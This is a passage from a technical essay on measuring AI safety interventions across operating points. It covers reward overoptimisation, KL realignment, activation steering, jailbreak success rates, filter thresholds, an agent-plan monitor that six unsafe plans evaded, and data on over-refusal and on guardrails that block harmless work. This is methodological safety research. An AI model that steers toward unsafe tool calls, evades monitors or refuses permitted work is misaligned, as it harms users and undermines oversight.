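Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their best-of-n curves, as did *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The estimator is least reliable when n is close to the pool size N. At n = N, the estimate for each prompt rests on a single answer, so the pool should be much larger than the largest n of interest. Neighbouring points also share most of their answers, which makes the curve look smooth even when it is wrong.

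The estimator also cannot correct a poor measure of quality. *WebGPT* ranked answers with one reward model and judged them with another, trained on separate data. The second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but according to the paper it would probably overestimate quality at much larger n, where it would be overoptimised too.

### Checkpoints and mixed weights

Using saved checkpoints takes less compute than any other substitute for new training runs. KL divergence rises steadily during reinforcement learning, so a single run passes through a range of divergences. Checkpoints could have replaced penalised runs in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments they would have made the KL penalty look worse than it was.

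A checkpoint can also misrepresent a shorter training run. Many recipes, including the one Guan and colleagues used for DPO, lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from halfway through has not been through that final stage, so it differs from a finished run of half the length.

Another shortcut is to average the weights of the original and trained models in different proportions, as Wang and colleagues did for unlearning. The resulting curve may be better or worse than the one from retraining. *Rewarded soups* (2023) mixed models trained on different rewards, and some mixtures did better than models trained directly on a combination of those rewards. The paper suggests this may be because averaging also evens out random variation in the weights.

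### Changing the KL weight after training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, change the effective KL weight while the model is writing. The best policy under a KL penalty is the original one reweighted by exp(r/β), so dividing the trained model's probability for an answer by the original's recovers that factor, up to a constant. Raising it to the power λ gives the best policy for a KL weight of β/λ:

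π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^λ

The original model corresponds to λ = 0 and the trained one to λ = 1. Setting λ = 2 corresponds to half the KL weight. If the original model gives two answers equally often and the trained model prefers one by 3 to 1, the odds at λ = 2 are 9 to 1.

The formula is exact for whole answers if training reached the optimum, but nobody can compute it over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues instead apply it one token at a time, mixing the two models' raw token scores in the proportions λ and 1 − λ.

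Mixing token by token can give a different result from applying the formula to whole answers. Suppose half of the original model's answers open with "No" and half with "Yes", and the "Yes" answers split evenly between a good one and a bad one. After training, the model says "No" half the time and gives the good "Yes" answer the other half, never the bad one. At λ = 2, the formula for whole answers gives the good "Yes" answer a probability of 67%. Mixing token by token leaves it at 50%, because training did not change the probability of the first word.

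Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on a small model trained to summarise Reddit posts with a KL weight of β = 0.1. They compared realigned and retrained versions at weights from 0.2 to 0.01. The two versions' win rates, judged by Google's PaLM 2, generally agreed, and both showed that 0.1 was too strict. The versions diverged as λ grew on another measure, how often a model assigned a higher probability to the summary people preferred. The approximation is therefore safer for settings between the reference model and the trained model than for settings beyond the trained model.

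The shortcut can help choose a strength for retraining, as a sweep on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, shows. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, were already near their peak at λ = 0.5, so the team retrained the model at the matching weight of β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the released one, and 30.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 12.7%. The model had scored 36.5% on those problems before DPO, so one training run recovered most of the mathematical ability that DPO had removed.

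Running two models together doubles the time and memory needed to generate an answer. Mixing their weights avoids this, but Liu and colleagues got worse results that way. They suggest using realignment to find promising KL weights, then retraining only at those. The derivation doesn't cover refusal training without a KL penalty. Mixing still produces models of intermediate strength in that case, but they may not match any particular amount of training.

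Developers can also plan for a curve before training starts. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) trained a classifier that takes the strength of its fairness penalty as an extra input. Training repeatedly draws random strengths, so the finished model can run at any of them. They report that this reduces computation by a factor of ten or more. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) uses a similar method. In theory, a single model matches separately trained ones if it is large enough, but both papers tested classifiers, not models that write text.

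### Why the best setting looks better than it is

When points are easy to measure, testing more of them can worsen the kind of bias found in the min-p comparison, where the sampler tested at more settings had more chances of a lucky score. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.1 points too high on average. With two settings the excess is 1.1 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. The excess grows slowly because the expected maximum of N standard normal variables never exceeds √(2 ln N), a classical result that Yu and colleagues use in their analysis of best-of-n. Even 1,000 settings would add at most about 7.4 points on average.

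The calculation assumes that errors are independent across settings. If researchers test every setting on the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and doesn't change which setting scores highest. If three-quarters of the error variance is shared in this way, the excess for ten settings falls to about 1.5 points.

To avoid selection bias, researchers usually choose a setting on one set of prompts and report its score on another. They need to do the same for a frontier, because drawing a line through the best observed points favors lucky results. They can pick the frontier settings on the first set, then plot only those settings' scores on the second. For trained methods, they also need to repeat runs with different random seeds, because testing on new prompts can't show whether a single run turned out well by chance.

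Even a curve measured on fresh data has a margin of error. Taufiq and colleagues tested one model on two samples from COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend. One curve looked clearly worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%, although both came from the same model. To avoid such false conclusions, they draw a band around the curve, starting from an interval for each measured rate. With m test examples and a permitted error probability of ε, one simple interval extends

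√(ln(2/ε) / 2m)

on either side of the measured rate. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. Narrowing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 examples. These intervals cover one setting at a time. To cover ten settings at once, we can divide ε by ten, which widens the interval for 1,000 examples to 5.5 points.

### Where the grid ends

A sweep can also mislead because of the values it leaves out. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) steered six models with vectors associated with unsafe tool calls, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Adding the vector should make these calls more common, and subtracting it should make them rarer. The paper tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction.

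They used 35 scenarios to build the vectors, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test, and kept closely related scenarios in the same set. A strength qualified only if accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by at most 5 percentage points and each of four failure rates, such as the share of malformed answers, rose by at most 5 points. From the qualifying strengths, they chose the smallest whose effect was within one standard error of the best. This rule reduces the chance of choosing an unnecessarily strong setting because of noise.

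For both Qwen models, the rule selected +8, the strongest value tested. The rule selects a weaker setting if its result is close to the best, so every weaker qualifying strength must have done clearly worse. The effect was therefore probably still growing at +8, and the peak of the curve is unknown. In the 9-billion-parameter model, unsafe calls rose from zero to 76.5%, while accuracy on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 points.

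For Ministral-3-8B, the rule chose −0.25, the weakest strength tested, which cut unsafe calls from 20.6% to 14.6%. Bonás and colleagues attribute the small effect to the limits on side effects. The next strength tested was −0.5, so an intermediate value such as −0.4 might have stayed within those limits and cut unsafe calls further.

A selection set must contain failures to show which setting prevents them. No negative strength could be chosen for the Qwen models, because neither made any eligible calls in the 340 unsteered answers used for selection. In the final test, the smaller model made unsafe calls in 19 of 800 unsteered answers.

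The limit on side effects held on 914 new tool tasks, where accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points. But the published intervals leave out the uncertainty in choosing the strengths, which researchers could include by repeating the whole selection on each resampled dataset. Bonás and colleagues also acknowledge that they had seen earlier results on the final scenarios, so their last round of tests was not an independent replication.

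Doubling the strength at each step covers a wide range with few measurements but leaves large gaps. A grid of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would have missed the peak in misaligned answers that Cao and colleagues found at α = 2.5. It makes sense to start with a doubling grid, discard settings at which the output has collapsed, and add points wherever the results change quickly. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid should be extended.

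### Settings fixed in advance

Guan and colleagues at Peking University avoided most of the selection problem by fixing their steering strengths before the main comparison. For each of three models, they used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train with DPO and to build three steering methods. Two of the steering methods add a vector of length 1. One uses a difference of averages, and the other uses a direction learned by a probe. The third method, flow steering, uses a small network to move activations from unsafe towards safe. Its strength is the duration T of that movement.

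The team fixed the coefficient at 1 for the two vector methods and T at 0.7 for flow steering. It tuned only the layer, using 64 prompts to choose from four candidates between about 50% and 90% of the way through each model. With so few prompts, the best of four equally good layers could look about 6 points better than it is. The 64 prompts seem to be among the 313 in the main test, so the results there may look perhaps a point better than they should.

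A role-play jailbreak called AIM succeeded 41.1% of the time on the untreated models, 2.7% after DPO and 30.8% with flow steering. With the two vector methods, it still succeeded about 41% of the time. DPO's lead depended on the amount of data, though. In a separate sweep on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a second jailbreak succeeded at these rates:

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
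| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

The curves cross somewhere between 500 and 1,000 pairs. The exact point is uncertain because each figure from 500 pairs upwards comes from a single run. Across three seeds in another experiment, flow steering's results had an average standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for DPO.

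The vector methods' lack of effect could mean that they don't work or that a coefficient of 1 was too weak. After the main comparison, the team tried coefficients from 0.5 to 4 at several layers. On Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 36% to 43% of the time across all settings, compared with 37% without steering. A coefficient of 4 may still be too low for this model family, since Bhandari and Wade steered Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 40 and a vector of the same length. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of averages raised attack success from 38.8% to 61.8% at a coefficient of 4, the opposite of the intended effect. The team didn't test negative coefficients, so we don't know whether reversing the vector would have helped.

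Flow steering turned out to have better settings than the one in the main comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the team had used layer 16:

| T | Layer 16: attacks that succeeded | Layer 16: harmless requests refused | Layer 8: attacks that succeeded | Layer 8: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.5% | 19.0% | 39.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 16.5% |
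| 0.7 | 35.6% | 23.0% | 26.6% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 11.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.0% | 28.5% | 47.4% | 10.0% |

Layer 8 at T = 0.7 dominates every tested setting of layer 16. Layer 16 had been chosen from four original candidates, but it was the shallowest of them, and a better layer lay outside the grid. The strength also needs a sweep at each layer. In the table, raising T from 1 to 1.5 slightly reduced attack success at layer 16 but nearly doubled it at layer 8.

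Flow steering probably wouldn't have outperformed DPO even with better settings when both had all 5,406 pairs. On Qwen2.5-14B, the best flow steering setting in the published sweep cut attack success from 32.0% to 17.2%. With DPO, attack success on that model was 6.7% and 4.8% on the two main jailbreaks, although the sweep used a different mix of attacks and gave flow steering less training.

Guan and colleagues kept their original settings for the main results, but retrained the layer 8 version on the full data to see whether its advantage lasted. AIM at first succeeded 7.7% of the time with layer 8 and 15.3% with layer 16. After they fine-tuned the underlying model on ordinary, harmless instructions and applied the same steering again, AIM succeeded 71.2% of the time with layer 8 and 9.9% with layer 16. Layer 8, the best setting in the sweep, was therefore a much worse choice than layer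 16 for a model that developers would later update.

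## When is a single operating point enough?

People deciding whether to use a chatbot, or whether to allow it on the market, need to know how it behaves at the setting its developer has chosen. One careful measurement at that setting is enough for this purpose, and results at settings nobody uses may only distract them.

Testing one setting also gives a more precise result. Suppose a team can pay people to judge 5,000 answers. If all the answers come from one setting, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. If the team divides them equally among five settings, the margin is 3.1 points at each. Searches for jailbreaks are even harder to divide, because attackers adapt to the specific system they attack. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers and found one serious vulnerability. If those attempts had been divided equally among three settings,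 attackers could easily have found no serious vulnerability at the production setting.

Testing more settings may also require more training runs, and it gives researchers more results to pick from, which can introduce selection bias. A team avoids this bias by naming its setting in advance and testing it on fresh prompts.

These are good reasons to spend most of the testing budget on the deployed setting, but a team can still test others. With 4,000 answers at the deployed setting and 500 at each of two neighbouring settings, the margins of error are 1.5 and 4.4 points respectively. If the setting is a classifier's threshold, testing the neighbouring settings requires no new answers. Publishing results for every setting it ran also prevents a team from leaving out the unfavourable ones.

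A deployed system may also have more than one setting. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Settings change after release too. Constantin reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, so any earlier measurement of those blocks is out of date. Even a fixed threshold can produce different error rates when the model or the requests change.

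### Why the average over a curve can mislead

Most of a curve may be irrelevant to a particular operator. A filter setting that blocks a fifth of harmless requests is useless to most services, however many attacks it stops. Summaries such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC) include performance at such settings.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, found a deeper problem with AUC. If we know how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, we can find the threshold that minimises the total loss. If we don't know, we can calculate the minimum loss for many possible cost ratios and take a weighted average. Hand proved that AUC amounts to an average of this kind:

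average loss = 2 · π₀ · π₁ · (1 − AUC)

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of harmful and harmless cases. The trouble is that the weights come from the classifier's own scores, so AUC weights the cost ratios differently for each classifier.

Take two invented classifiers, each of which gives only two scores, on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
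| Harmful requests flagged | 75% | 50% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 25% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cost ratios behind the AUC | Half the weight on a false alarm being three times as bad as a miss, half on the reverse | A quarter on only false alarms mattering, three-quarters on a miss being twice as bad |

Hand says this is like measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The tie between A and B doesn't help an operator choose between them. If a miss counts as a loss of 2 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, A's loss is 0.75 for each pair of one harmful and one harmless request, and B's is 1. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 3, A's loss is 1 and B's is 0.5.

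Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. AUC and H ranked two simple classifiers for bank customers in opposite orders. The first had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. Both classifiers were poor and the differences were small. H's default weights favour cost ratios near one to one, which would suit few safety filters. Hand recommends that researchers who know more about the costs also use their own weights.

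Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defend AUC against this criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. Hand concedes that AUC has a consistent meaning as the average true positive rate when every false positive rate is equally likely, but he objects that operators choose the false positive rate, while the problem determines the costs. Neither interpretation helps much for a safety filter, because no operator considers a 60% false positive rate as likely as a 0.1% one.

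Hand's argument counts against the average but not against the curve itself. By the same argument, a single point is best justified when an operator knows the cost ratio exactly. That ratio then gets all the weight, so only the loss at its best threshold matters.

### Choosing a setting from stated costs

Operators rarely know exactly how bad each kind of error is, but they can often say roughly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Vickers and Elkin turned such judgements into a method for evaluating medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The method starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment.

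Suppose a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. Among five men at exactly that risk, one on average has cancer and four would have the biopsy for nothing. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, each false positive counts for p/(1 − p) of a true positive, which gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

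where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N people.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) applied this to 740 men who had biopsies, 192 of whom had cancer. At p = 25%, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy had a net benefit of 0.117, equivalent to finding 11.7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The formula gives a net benefit of 0.013 for biopsying every man and always gives zero for biopsying nobody.

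The study plotted net benefit for many values of p, the risk of cancer at which a man would choose a biopsy, but only about 10% to 40% was considered realistic. Few men would wait until their risk reached 50%, since that would mean an unnecessary biopsy was as bad as a missed cancer. The model did better than biopsying everyone or no one throughout the realistic range, so nobody needed an exact p to decide that it was useful.

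The same formula can be used to choose between the two filter settings described earlier for a service with a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The table gives the net benefit per million requests under two judgements about how bad the filter's errors are.

| Setting | A miss is as bad as 99 wrongful blocks (p = 1%) | A miss is as bad as 1,999 wrongful blocks (p = 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 |
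| 85% caught, 0.1% false positives | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| 95% caught, 1% false positives | −6.0 | 90.0 |
| Block everything | −10,000 | −400 |

The filter that catches more harmful requests is worse than no filter under the first judgement, but the best choice under the second. The two settings are equally good when a miss is as bad as about 900 wrongful blocks.

Many developers instead cap false positives, as Anthropic did for its classifiers, and choose the setting that catches the most within that cap. A cap is easier to agree on and check, but it also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. In this example, a 0.1% cap is too tight for an operator who thinks a miss is worse than 900 wrongful blocks.

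Once the cap or the costs are fixed, a user needs only the result at the chosen setting. The developer still has to measure other settings to choose it, and readers with different costs need those results too.

### An agent monitor whose thresholds hardly mattered

Some interventions behave almost the same at every setting, so one point is enough to describe them. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent runs any tools. The monitor can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision. It relies mainly on fixed rules, such as a ban on unauthorised actions, and a scan for risky inputs such as passwords. A learned risk score with two thresholds settles some of the remaining cases.

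Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor on 128 artificial plans. It caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and interrupted one of the 25 safe ones. They report that both rates stayed the same at every combination of thresholds they tried, so reporting a single setting would have lost no information about those two measures.

One threshold could not have affected either rate. When a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, this threshold determines whether the monitor blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. The paper counts both responses as catching the plan, so we can tell from the design alone that sweeping this threshold would not change the catch rate.

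The other threshold could have mattered, because it determines when the monitor asks for confirmation of a plan that the rules would let through. Hossain and colleagues attribute the flat result to the rules and the scan flagging every unsafe plan, but six unsafe plans got through. The catch rate was reportedly the same even at a threshold of 0.10, which would mean that all six had risk scores below 0.10. Hossain and colleagues expect the thresholds to matter more on a test set with more medium-risk plans.

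The thresholds did affect how often the monitor chose the right one of its four responses, with published figures ranging from 59% to 67%. The top figure matches 42 correct choices out of 63, the size of the validation set, and the paper elsewhere gives 64% for the same setting on the 128 test plans. Choosing the right response matters to users because a request for confirmation is much less disruptive than a block.

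The result may not carry over to other plans. The monitor interrupted 16 of 35 harmless plans from a harder set, written without reference to the rules' vocabulary. A single operating point is enough for the catch rate on the artificial plans, but we know that only because the team tested other settings.

### Five levels of strictness

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found the opposite pattern in software that controls which tools an automated system may use. They tested five sets of rules, called policy packs, each stricter than the last. P0 has no rules. P1 checks the format of each call, and P2 adds lists of allowed and forbidden tools. P3 adds limits on the inputs and on the number and cost of calls, and P4 adds human approval for risky actions and removes secrets from outputs.

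The tests replayed recorded sequences of tool calls using simulated tools and no language model. Sigdel and Baral inserted unsafe calls and faults such as timeouts, then ran each pack 45 times.

| Policy pack | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed | Calls made ÷ calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.8 |
| P1 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
| P2 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
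| P3 | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 1.7 |
| P4 | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4 |

P3 achieves most of the prevention and completes twice as many tasks as P4. A team would conclude that such rules do nothing if it tested only P2, or that they make the system nearly useless if it tested only P4.

The last comparison is between only six completed runs and three, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 in the paper's significance test). The drop from 16 completed runs at P2 to six at P3 is much clearer (p = 0.002).

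The apparent loss of usefulness from stricter rules also depends on the measure. P3 and P4 block the same share of harmless calls, so the extra strictness causes no loss on that measure, although the completion rate halves. The completion rate may exaggerate the loss, because a run counts as a success only if it finishes within budget and without a policy violation, and a pack with more rules gives a run more ways to fail. The last column of the table improves with strictness partly because a system that blocks more calls makes fewer of them. Sigdel and Baral likewise attribute the shorter delays under strict packs partly to earlier refusals. A report that measured lost usefulness by either the last column or the delays would make the strictest pack look best.

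### How Anthropic reports its settings

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing and safety, with each major model. The summaries in its 2026 cards mostly give one overall result per model for harmful answers and over-refusal. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reports "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model" and high rates of harmless answers to harmful requests.

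In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but handled single harmful requests badly a little more often than other recent Claude models did. This result is hard to interpret because the new model may have a worse trade-off or may only be more lenient. Results at a second level of strictness could show which explanation is right. The card does mention one such change in strictness, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, which improved how the model handled harmful requests.

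*Section 8*, an outside summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, 1.4 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6. The share of other responses therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. These figures are for one setting, and readers also need the change in over-refusal to judge whether the trade-off got worse.

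Anthropic has published something close to two points on a capability curve for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic put both in one benchmark table, as the blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, though paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because the weights are the same, this comparison measures how much capability is lost to stricter safeguards much more cleanly than a comparison of two different models would.

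Even one deployed setting can have several scores. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, included the older model's answers in its scores. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, so the choice can change a score considerably.

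Anthropic has also described the trade-off in words. It first gave Fable 5 some safeguards that users could not see, then made them visible. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that users can get around visible safeguards more easily, so resisting jailbreaks would produce more false positives until its classifiers improved. An operator planning to use the model would need to know how many more false positives to expect, and how much accepting them improves robustness.

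The company's research papers give more detail than these summaries, including the limits its classifiers had to meet and comparisons of several systems. OpenAI, by contrast, tested one amount of training for each method in its paper on safe completions.

### A minimum report

A full curve is often unnecessary. Six items would let most readers judge a safety intervention, at modest cost.

- The deployed setting, with its benefit and side effects. Users experience this setting, so it deserves the largest share of the test budget. If a second model answers flagged requests, the report should give scores with and without those answers.
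- At least one weaker and one stronger setting. They should be far enough away to change the benefit or the side effects by more than the margin of error. Readers can then see what a small change in strictness would gain or lose, and whether a rival method improves the trade-off or only sits elsewhere on the same curve.
- The same system with the intervention switched off. P2's completion rate of 36% looks like the price of its rules until we see that the system completed just as many tasks without them.
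- A measure of side effects that responds to the intervention. The share of harmless calls blocked could not distinguish P3 from P4, and a multiple-choice test barely registered steering that damaged longer written answers.
- How the team chose the setting. This means the settings it tried, the data it used, and the cap or cost ratio it applied. Readers who weigh the costs differently can then tell whether the choice suits them, and they can judge how much selection may have flattered the result.
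- The uncertainty, including the number of test cases and, for trained methods, the variation between repeated runs. P4's completion rate looks precise at 6.7%, but it comes from three successes in 45 runs.

For the policy packs, testing only P3, its neighbours P2 and P4, and the baseline P0 would have taken 180 runs instead of 225 and shown nearly everything in the table. A method whose benefit may rise and then fall needs to be tested at more settings, because the peak can lie between or beyond the ones tested. When the design guarantees that a setting cannot affect a measure, as with the first NEXUS threshold and the catch rate, testing neighbouring settings adds no information about that measure.
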